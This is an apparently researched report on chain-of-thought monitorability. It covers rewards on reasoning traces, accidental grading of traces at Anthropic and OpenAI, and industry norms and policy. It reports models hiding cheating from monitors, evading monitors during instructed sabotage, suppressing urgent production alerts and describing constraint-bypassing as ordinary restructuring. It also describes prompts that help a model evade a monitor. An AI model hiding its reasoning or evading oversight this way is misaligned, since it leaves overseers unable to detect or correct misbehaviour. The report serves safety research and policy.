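The closest experiment to the missing comparison used a length penalty. In a second paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty on long traces that applied only when the answer was correct. They measured the geometric mean of legibility and coverage throughout training.

| Benchmark | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
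|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The largest fall, on GPQA-Diamond, matches what one would see if every trace kept a legibility score of 4 while coverage dropped from about 3.6 to 3.0. So a trace reward that ignores meaning can still reduce monitorability after only 200 steps. However, there was no reinforcement learning run of the same length without the penalty, so some of the loss could come from the training itself.

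The result is more relevant to Kimi K2's token budgets than to R1's language reward, because shortening a trace means leaving something out, while a model can change a trace's language and keep every step. Even with the length penalty, the model may have cut mostly text it didn't need. The average trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, but the share of traces with at least one passage that measurably changed the chance of the final answer fell only from 41.9% to 37.4%, a difference well within the margin of error.

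*Monitorability Is Trainable* is mainly about repairing such losses. It uses a version of the informativeness reward that focuses on the least informative traces and limits how far the model's outputs may shift for a given trace. Starting from the most compressed model, this method recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It also partly repaired a small model that had learned to hide its cheating in a coding task. A monitor caught 1.4% of that model's cheating before the repair and 37% afterwards, when it raised false alarms on about 4% of honest attempts. The model also cheated much less often, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

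These experiments included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model DeepSeek used for its language ablation. Anwar and colleagues gave monitors the beginning of a trace and asked them to predict whether the response would be safe. With a Qwen3.5 model as the monitor, balanced accuracy (where guessing scores 50%) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and by about five percentage points on each of two similar benchmarks. The informativeness reward acted directly on the text of the trace, so training on traces can make them more useful to a monitor when the reward depends on what the trace reveals about the output. A language reward doesn't depend on that, so there is no reason to expect the same gain from it.

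### Does the model use what it writes?

A trace can contain every necessary step and still have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by cutting the trace short. Suppose a model has written only "Twelve pens make four packs of three" when the researchers make it answer. If it already gives its final answer, £8, as confidently as it would after the full trace, the rest of the trace didn't affect the answer. They repeat this at every point in the trace and average the change in the answer's probability to get a measure they call causal importance.

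Their second measure, sufficiency, concerns what an outsider can learn from the trace. They remove the answer from the trace and ask another model to work it out, once with the question and once without it. If both answers match, the trace counts as sufficient. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every step.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks with outcome rewards alone. The trace's causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and its sufficiency on 17. On the tasks where both ended up low, the model hadn't needed to write out its reasoning. Models trained to answer those tasks directly did about five percentage points better on average than models trained to reason first. This fits Korbak's argument that traces are informative mainly on tasks too hard to do without them, since most of these puzzles evidently didn't require a trace.

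Two changes to training reversed the decline. One added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. This raised whichever measure was rewarded, generally raised the other too, and left accuracy about the same. Sufficiency still improved under a stricter test that removed any restatement of the question from the trace, so the improvement didn't come only from the model copying the question into its trace.

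The other change is closer to what DeepSeek did with its cold-start data. For eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. They had asked o3-mini to explain its steps as if teaching a student.

| Example traces | Causal importance after training | Sufficiency after training |
|---|---|---|
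| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. So training on clearly written example traces can lead a model to rely more on what it writes, which counts against the view that any curation for readability makes models rely less on their traces. But the experiment compared clear examples with no examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of readability. That would require training one group of models on tidy traces and another on untidy traces with the same steps. The o3-mini traces were also full of concrete intermediate results, whereas DeepSeek edited R1's cold-start traces for a conversational tone.

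### Making a model think in another language

A language reward moves reasoning from the language a model tends to use into the user's. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how this switch affects faithfulness in distilled versions of R1 and two Qwen3 models. They switched the language without training the models, by starting each trace with a sentence in the target language. The models then continued in that language most of the time.

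In one test, the researchers changed a number in the last sentence of a trace, as if the pen trace had ended with £9. A model that then answers £9 has relied on that sentence. The figures below show how often models answered school mathematics questions with the false number.

| Model | English | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 62% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 63% | 54% |
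| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 57% | 59% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English. The pattern is clear for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillations, but the gap is slight in German for the smallest model in the table, and the Llama model relies on its trace least in Chinese. Qwen3 almost never repeated the false number in any of these languages. In a different test, where the researchers deleted the last third of the trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost more accuracy in English (26 percentage points) than in French (21) or Chinese (14).

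If the conclusion holds, it slightly favors language rewards, because moving a trace out of English would make the model depend on it more. But repeating a false number doesn't show that the trace reveals the model's reasoning. The model may be able to notice and correct the wrong £9 in English but lack the skill to do so in Thai. Training with a language reward would give it practice in the new language, which might remove the difference.

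Forcing a model to reason in a particular language can also make its reasoning worse. When Zhao and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B a Chinese question with a trace the model had written in Telugu, its accuracy was 40%, compared with 87% for a Telugu question with a Chinese trace. A monitor reading the Telugu trace would be reading poorer reasoning, regardless of how closely that reasoning was connected to the answer.

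### OpenAI's tests of open-weight models

The evaluations OpenAI published in December 2025 included two open-weight reasoning models, Kimi K2 Thinking and the small DeepSeek model R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor. Scores also varied with the kind of behaviour and were very low on a test of whether a model was reasoning towards agreeing with the user.

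A ranking of models from different developers can't isolate the effect of a trace reward, since the models differ in almost everything else. Size alone can affect the ranking. OpenAI trained a series of models with increasing amounts of pretraining and found that, at the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that reasons briefly. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could therefore rank above or below Kimi K2 Thinking for reasons unrelated to trace rewards.

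Monitorability held up over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. But OpenAI says it avoids directly optimizing the reasoning traces of its frontier models, so those runs are evidence about outcome rewards rather than rewards on the traces. Newer closed models have since become harder to monitor.

A related paper, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, examines whether models can control how they write their traces. It describes more than 13,000 tasks that pair a problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many noted in the trace that they were failing to comply but continued anyway.

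In two open-weight families, larger models followed these instructions somewhat more often, though the effect levelled off. In contrast, during reinforcement learning on mathematics, the compliance of a 7-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo-3 family fell by more than a factor of ten.

Language rewards could therefore reduce monitorability in a way that has little to do with what any single trace discloses. A model trained with one learns to keep a surface property of its trace steady while it solves a problem, which is a form of the control that OpenAI measures. If this skill carried over to other properties, such as which topics to leave out, the model could more easily evade a monitor. No one seems to have tested this. The informativeness reward in *Monitorability Is Trainable* didn't meaningfully increase control on GPQA after the researchers adjusted for trace length, but that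 reward doesn't train a model to keep a surface property steady.

### How to run the missing comparison

An experiment on monitorability could follow R1's ablation. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the language-consistency reward is a one-line formula. Researchers would train two copies on the same questions for the same number of steps, adding the reward to only one. Training a third copy with a judge model that scores readability would show whether rewarding style reduces monitorability more than rewarding language consistency does.

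The training questions would need to give the model a chance to cheat. On DeepSeek's ordinary mathematics and coding problems, it might have nothing to disclose. The flawed coding task would work well, because its hidden third test shows whether the model cheated without anyone having to read the trace.

Researchers could measure monitorability with the tests that OpenAI released in April 2026. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides most of the company's datasets and the code for its main metric. In its basic form, the metric multiplies the share of real cases that a monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. For example, a monitor that flags 80% of cheating attempts and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72.

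Guan and colleagues point out that monitoring can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't read information that is there. A language reward could easily make traces more readable while also making them leave out more of the relevant information, and a single score would combine the two effects. Translating every trace into English before the monitor reads it would help separate them. If the model trained with the reward scores higher on the original traces and the same on the translated ones, the reward has made the text easier to read without removing information. If it scores lower on the translated traces, the reward has probably made the model disclose less.

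Noise could hide a small effect. In an OpenAI test of whether models deliberately underperform, monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run. By then the model had almost stopped underperforming, so the metric was picking up random variation. Guan and colleagues now split the samples for each question in two, use one part to decide whether there is a real effect to detect, and compute the score on the other. Experiments would also need several training runs per reward. In the attempt to repair the small model that hid its cheating, the share of cheating that the monitor caught had a standard error of seven percentage points across five runs.

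DeepSeek's model may also be too consistent a starting point, since it mixed languages only a little even without the reward. A language reward would have far more mixing to remove in QwQ-32B-Preview, which switched languages on most of the Chinese problems that Li, Xin and colleagues gave it.

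## Have the companies whose researchers signed the 2025 paper left their own traces untrained?

The companies have not left their traces entirely untrained. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid scoring the trace, but both have found that part of their training scored it by accident. Google DeepMind has said much less about its practice. All three have reported that newer models are harder to monitor, though accidental scoring is probably not the main reason.

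### What the companies have said

OpenAI has explained its position most fully. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, it warned that training a model's reasoning traces directly can hide misbehaviour without ending it. In 2025 it assured METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that GPT-5 had faced "no direct training pressure" to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning.

That assurance is narrow, because a reward for tidy English puts pressure on a trace without being meant to hide anything, and so might a new safety method whose side effects nobody has studied. OpenAI also trains on traces in at least one way, since its deliberative alignment safety method fine-tunes a model on example traces that reason about safety rules. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident that there are no significant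 direct CoT grading pressures". This covers any grading of the trace, whatever its purpose, but because it is limited to "significant" and "direct" pressures, it does not rule out small accidents or pressure that reaches the trace indirectly.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about disclosing whether it trains on its models' reasoning traces. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a section on whether the model's reasoning was faithful, but did not mention whether Anthropic had trained on that reasoning. Anthropic clarified the point for both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in Haiku's card, then apparently left it out of the card for Opus 4.5. The omission may have been an oversight, but readers could not tell from the cards whether Anthropic had changed its practice.

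Google DeepMind also did not say in late 2025 whether it had left its own reasoning traces untrained. Its more recent disclosures about Gemini 4 Argon, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* summarizes, include a legibility score, but that score doesn't show whether the traces were trained.

### Anthropic's accidents

If a programming error sends the grader the trace as well as the answer during training, the trace can affect the reward even though nobody meant to score it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three such incidents at Anthropic. Redwood is an AI safety non-profit, and some of its staff signed the 2025 paper. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, reports a fourth incident.

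| Claude models | Episodes with the trace exposed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | No figure | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | A separate technical error |
| Mythos 5 | "A small fraction" | Technical errors |

Anthropic noticed the smaller error in Opus 4.6 and reported it in that model's system card. The larger error also affected Opus 4.6, but it went unnoticed long enough to affect Mythos Preview too. According to a passage quoted beneath Redwood's post, apparently from Anthropic's own account, the larger error occurred in three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

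Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort by having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. With 8% of episodes affected, the sample would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. To catch that one, Redwood suggests an automated test that alters only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake.

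Redwood worries more about what the repeated accidents suggest about Anthropic's procedures than about the damage to these models. A company that cannot keep a signal out of training when it means to may also misjudge its other safety tests, and such mistakes would be more dangerous with more capable models. But Redwood adds that Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk relied little on monitorability, so protecting the trace was not a top priority. Redwood therefore does not take the accidents as typical of how carefully Anthropic handles the central parts of its safety plan. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic likewise counts monitoring inside other organizations, including monitoring of visible reasoning, as only a weak safeguard against misuse of the model's position there.

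It is harder to tell what Anthropic changed afterwards. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, so its training may have begun before a fix was in place. The fix may also have failed. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for signs of damage, and the results are discussed below. Anthropic discussed the subject again in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discussed that passage under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

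### OpenAI's accident

Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI then disclosed that it, too, had had an accident. It had scanned past training runs with a system it built to detect training on traces, and found that some graders had been able to read the traces. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that 1.5% of attempts were affected for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Instant was also affected.

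OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Letting the graders read the trace had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood largely agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. Its remaining doubt is about rare disclosures. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one trace in a thousand, and the affected grader marked down only those traces, the penalty would fall on about 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, which appears to be a mistake.) The effect on average rewards would be too small to notice, and a general monitorability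 score might not change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

Whether a model would learn to drop a rare admission from its trace depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood reasons that OpenAI's comparison could have missed a grader that changed its verdict on 1% of the attempts it scored. Redwood guesses that the whole run covered ten trillion tokens, in which case up to 1.5 billion tokens would have been under pressure. OpenAI tested how much pressure it takes to change a trace, and all but one of its experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had. But the experiments measured properties such as how confident the trace sounded, and a model might learn to drop a rare admission faster or more slowly.

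Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed admissions of this kind. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something damaging, because the model would need to reason about the attempt. But researchers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

This result is reassuring, but it is known largely because OpenAI chose to search its training runs. There seems to be no public report of a similar accident at Google DeepMind, but that is weak evidence without knowing whether the company has searched its own runs in the same way.

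### Pressure that needs no access to the trace

Redwood Research argues that two indirect routes may well have mattered more than OpenAI's accident. One is spillover from answers to traces, which the 2025 paper had listed among its four threats.

The pen example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose the grader reads only the answer and penalizes any mention of the answer file, and the model originally discloses the copying in 50% of its answers and 80% of its traces. If training divides the odds of disclosure in an answer by nine, the rate in answers falls to 10%. The rate in traces would fall to 31% if the odds there were also divided by nine, or to 57% if they were divided by only three. The real factor depends on how sharply the model distinguishes between thinking and answering.

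Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude models don't distinguish very sharply between thinking and answering, since they sometimes do their thinking in the answer. He guesses that Claude writes down noticeably less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that spillover contributed more to this than the accidents did. He thinks such pressure mostly affects whether a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write down, and doesn't make the model much better at solving hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

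The other route is to start a new model from an older model's traces. DeepSeek did this when it restarted R1 from the base model, and OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes on earlier models' outputs. An accident in training one model could therefore affect its successors, even if the company made no mistakes in training them. One reader of Redwood's review suggested that fine-tuning on any set of traces might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, but guessed that this matters little if it happens before reinforcement learning.

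These routes make it hard to infer a model's training from its prose. Some researchers see Claude's orderly English as a sign of pressure on the trace, because OpenAI's o3, which was under less pressure, developed strange vocabulary. Others reply that traces from many developers read like ordinary English and that a good starting point could explain this. Settling the question would require fuller accounts of how companies train their models.

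### Monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use its traces. On tests where nobody encouraged the models to evade a monitor, Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces that omitted or softened the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Most of the gap disappeared when the traces were longer.

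Some differences were in wording. On coding tasks that the models could complete only by cheating, Sol more often wrote plainly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra tended to describe the same workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate. In a health-related test, an addition the researchers made to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its traces contained reasons that seemed independent of the addition. A readability reward would not penalize either kind of trace.

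Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning trace. On OpenAI's test of this, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. These results make OpenAI's earlier finding that reasoning models struggle to control their traces out of date.

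OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage in a simulated version of the company's systems, Astra evaded monitors that were given only the trace more often than Sol did, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that was also given its actions. However, it sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitoring system from raising its most urgent alert.

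OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it was better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. This is useful evidence, but if the monitor relied on the traces, less informative traces could account for some of the fall. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

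OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use and said it would not accept further decline beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved. The release still divided people who had been on the same side. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and colleagues of Greenblatt had signed the 2025 paper together. TNW (2026) reported that Pachocki, responding in an exchange with Greenblatt, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

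Anthropic reported a milder change. It judged Mythos 5 likely harder to monitor than its recent Opus models, and about as easy as Mythos Preview or slightly easier. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 followed instructions about its trace 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. But on mathematics and physics problems with known routes to the answer, Mythos 5 wrote down the route about as often as other Claude models.

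The wording of a tester's prompt strongly affects the result. In one of Anthropic's sabotage tests, Mythos 5 almost never evaded the monitor at first. After Anthropic searched for a better prompt, the model evaded the monitor 9.2% of the time, not far below the 14.4% it reached when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning. The better prompt gave the model a rigid template for its trace that left no room to mention the sabotage.

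Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its reasoning text and completing hidden tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. Google DeepMind describes monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but says the traces remain legible and informative. It found Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling traces of the same length.

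### What caused the decline?

The immediate cause of most of Astra's decline is that its traces are shorter and contain less, but it is not known why training produced such traces. Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so it relies less on a trace. Its control over the trace also increased during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. OpenAI found that this control and the ability to work without written reasoning rose together, but this is a correlation, and OpenAI is still investigating.

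Architecture is an obvious possible explanation, but the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed reports that Astra uses recurrent depth. It says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the increase in control. That statement does not cover Astra's greater ability to work without a trace, which recurrent depth would most obviously improve.

Direct scoring looks like a weaker explanation at OpenAI. The company is fairly confident that Astra's training included no significant amount of it, and GPT-5.4's monitorability stayed steady during the part of training in which graders read its traces. Spillover, inherited traces and ordinary pressure to finish a task in fewer tokens remain possible causes.

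The accidents are harder to rule out as a cause for Anthropic, because about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes were exposed and the model showed strong control over its trace. But it was also much more capable than its predecessors, which could explain that control. Opus 4.6 had a similar share of episodes exposed, so comparing its control with that of an Opus model trained without the error would help separate the two explanations.

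### How far does the contrast with open-weight developers hold?

The contrast with open-weight developers holds best for deliberate rewards. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia chose to score the language of the trace and described how they did it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their scoring of traces as a mistake, and it reached a minority of episodes, whereas DeepSeek applied its language reward throughout R1's reinforcement learning. There is too little information about Google DeepMind to draw the contrast with any confidence.

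The accidents were nevertheless inherently riskier than a language reward, because what a trace discloses may affect the score given by a grader that reads it. In this respect, the graders at Anthropic and OpenAI were more like R1's safety grader than its language formula, although DeepSeek intended its safety grader to judge the trace.

Unscored traces have not stayed easy to read, either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside excerpts from the agents' traces. DeepSeek meant its rewards to prevent this kind of difficulty.

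Anyone can download R1 and read its traces in full, but DeepSeek did not test whether its rewards made the traces less useful to a monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have run such tests and published unwelcome results, but outsiders largely have to rely on the companies' own accounts of how they trained their models.

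## Can the norm hold across the industry?

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which large AI companies cooperate on safety, has published the closest thing to an official wording of the norm. Its January 2026 issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (which shares its main title with the 2025 position paper), advises, "All else equal, prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice.'" Because monitoring would fail if a model's written thoughts diverged from its actions, the Forum recommends that developers avoid, "where appropriate", training the trace for any purpose except better outputs and actions.

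That wording is loose enough for a company that trains its traces to argue that all else was not equal. The Forum also accepts that other considerations may override its advice. It gives the example of process supervision, which might be worth using even if it makes traces less monitorable.

A developer could cite one of the Forum's recommendations against language-consistency rewards and another in favour of them. DeepSeek used such a reward to make R1's traces pleasant to read and accepted slightly worse coding results, so the purpose can't have been to improve outputs. But the Forum also suggests that developers turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable and its traces much harder to read, and dropping a language reward could be such a change.

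### Members and non-members

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six companies in June 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2026, the news list on the Forum's website showed no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia, which all reward their models for reasoning in one language, are outside the Forum. So are Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and JetBrains. Membership doesn't neatly separate closed developers from open-weight ones, though, since OpenAI released the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

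Some of the outsiders would struggle to qualify for the Forum. A member must publish guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of its models, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. According to World Journal's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試*, a Reuters story, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine large Chinese developers had released since 2021, of which 31, or 3.6%, had published safety results. The developers may test more than they publish, and the Forum asks for guidelines and review processes rather than results for every model. Still, companies that publish so little about safety seem unlikely to start with the monitorability of their traces.

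Relations between the two groups are also poor. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. DeepSeek is unlikely to take training advice from a body that its rivals use against it. But it could adopt the practice without joining, as it already did with R1's helpfulness grader.

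OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that it would operate without government oversight and might start by early 2027. Inspectors could then check whether developers follow the Forum's advice. Such checks would have been useful when graders at Anthropic and OpenAI read traces by accident, but they would not reach the developers who reward traces on purpose.

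### Why open-weight developers tidy their traces

Users can read an open-weight model's traces, so a trace that switches between languages looks like a fault in the product, and an offensive or dangerous one can embarrass the developer even if the final answer is harmless. In the position paper, Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors considered recommending that developers show traces to users, who could then report problems, but worried that this would create pressure to make traces "look safe" for legal and reputational reasons. They made no recommendation either way. The Forum declined to recommend publication for much the same reason.

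*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes two further reasons for closed developers to hide raw traces. Competitors could train on the traces, which also sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Once an open-weight developer publishes its weights, it can't stop competitors from training on the model's traces. It can keep dangerous information out of them only by changing what the model writes, which makes it tempting to penalise the content of the traces.

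A developer that runs its own chat service could address the product problem more gently by leaving the trace unscored and having a second model translate or tidy it for display. This would take some computing time, and people who download the weights would still see the raw text unless they also ran the second model. It would remove much of the commercial reason for a language reward but do little to reduce the legal risk, because anyone could still find the raw text.

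### Do Chinese content rules reach the trace?

People often attribute trace training at Chinese companies to China's content rules. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, summarize the country's Interim Measures as requiring AI services to conform to state ideology and barring politically sensitive content. A newer national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), has an annex on the main risks in training data and "generated content", which in the ordinary sense of the words includes a trace that a chat service displays.

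Still, it is an assumption that the rules cover traces, as no Chinese regulator seems to have said so publicly. The standard took effect in November 2025, ten months after R1's release, so it can't explain R1's safety grader, although older rules might. Enforcement is also uncertain. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, introduces its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* by doubting how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures on companies that compete so hard and update their models so quickly. In December 2026 Lianhe Zaobao reported that police inspecting registered AI services had complained that most operators still concentrated on making models "say fewer wrong things" and neglected other controls. This is consistent with rules aimed at what the public sees, but the report doesn't mention traces.

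Tests of the models have had mixed results. Qiu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China, then checked whether words from each topic appeared in the trace and in the answer.

| Result | Topics |
|---|---|
| No trace and no answer, only an error or a blank | 12 |
| Topic words in the trace but none in the answer | 72 |
| Topic words in both | 562 |

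None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China fell into the first two groups. When R1 did reply, its trace always dealt with the topic, even where its answer avoided it. This would be unlikely if a rule removed sensitive subjects from traces. The test is crude, because a trace can mention a subject while repeating the official line on it. But the pattern is encouraging for monitoring, because the traces still showed some of what the answers left out, even though DeepSeek had evidently put pressure on the answers.

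*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes different behavior in a related model, the 70-billion-parameter R1, which sometimes closed its trace without writing anything and then refused to answer. The paper calls this "thought suppression". The empty trace was probably not the main cause of these refusals, because the model refused only 3 out of 100 ordinary queries when the researchers forced it to skip its thinking. Censorship can therefore empty a trace, but an empty trace is easy to notice, so it is less of a problem for monitoring than a full trace that omits the one relevant thought.

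DeepSeek may have had the law in mind when it gave a safety grader access to R1's traces, but a company in any country might want to catch harmful content.

### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose leaving the trace unscored costs a developer c in complaints, lost customers and legal risk. Suppose it also makes the model easier to monitor, which is worth b to the developer and B to everyone else. The developer will leave the trace alone only if b > c. Society as a whole gains whenever b + B > c. If

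b < c < b + B,

the developer scores the trace even though everyone together would be better off if it didn't. With c = 3, b = 1 and B = 5, for instance, restraint would produce a net gain of 3 overall but leave the developer 2 worse off.

For an open-weight developer, b is probably small because other companies run the model. OpenAI reads traces to supervise its own agents, so it is directly harmed when the traces become less informative. If an American company runs an Alibaba model and the company's monitor misses something, Alibaba loses little beyond some reputation.

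In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the cost of preserving monitorability the "monitorability tax", as OpenAI does. They argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on how large this tax is relative to the public benefit. They worry mainly that developers will abandon human language in the trace because something else performs as well for less money. Language rewards involve a different trade-off, because dropping one would, if anything, slightly improve the model's test scores but make its traces less attractive.

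The value of B is also uncertain for language rewards, because no experiment has shown that they make models harder to monitor. If they make traces easier to read without removing anything, B is negative, so a developer that uses one slightly benefits everyone else and there is no coordination problem to solve. B is much more likely to be positive for content penalties, which can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour.

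Whether B is positive or negative, it grows in magnitude with the number of people who depend on the model. In a report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) attributes this to low cost, easy customization and good performance. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families. The report's Republican chairmen argued for restrictions because of concerns about security and dependence on China, not monitorability. But the adoption they describe also matters for monitorability, because even if all six Forum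 members followed the norm perfectly, companies in the Forum's home country would still be running agents whose traces other developers had trained.

### Anyone can retrain a downloaded model

Other companies can change an open-weight model's reasoning traces after the original developer releases it. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot. A company in that position can add its own language reward, length limit or content penalty. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. It also estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would take only a few thousand dollars of computing. Retraining traces may cost more or less than that, but the estimate suggests that the cost won't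 stop many companies.

A norm addressed only to the original developers would therefore miss some of the pressure on reasoning traces. Their restraint would still help, because many users run a model as released, and those who retrain it start from its existing behavior. Retraining can also improve monitorability. Anwar and colleagues partly restored it in a model that had learned to write shorter traces, and anyone can try the same on R1 without DeepSeek's permission.

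### Disclosure

Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman, who wrote *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to report five things regularly:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw traces and check the basic architecture
- how legible the traces are
- how faithful they are, on several kinds of test
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the trace than without it

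They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that each fully reports the last item and partly reports the other four.

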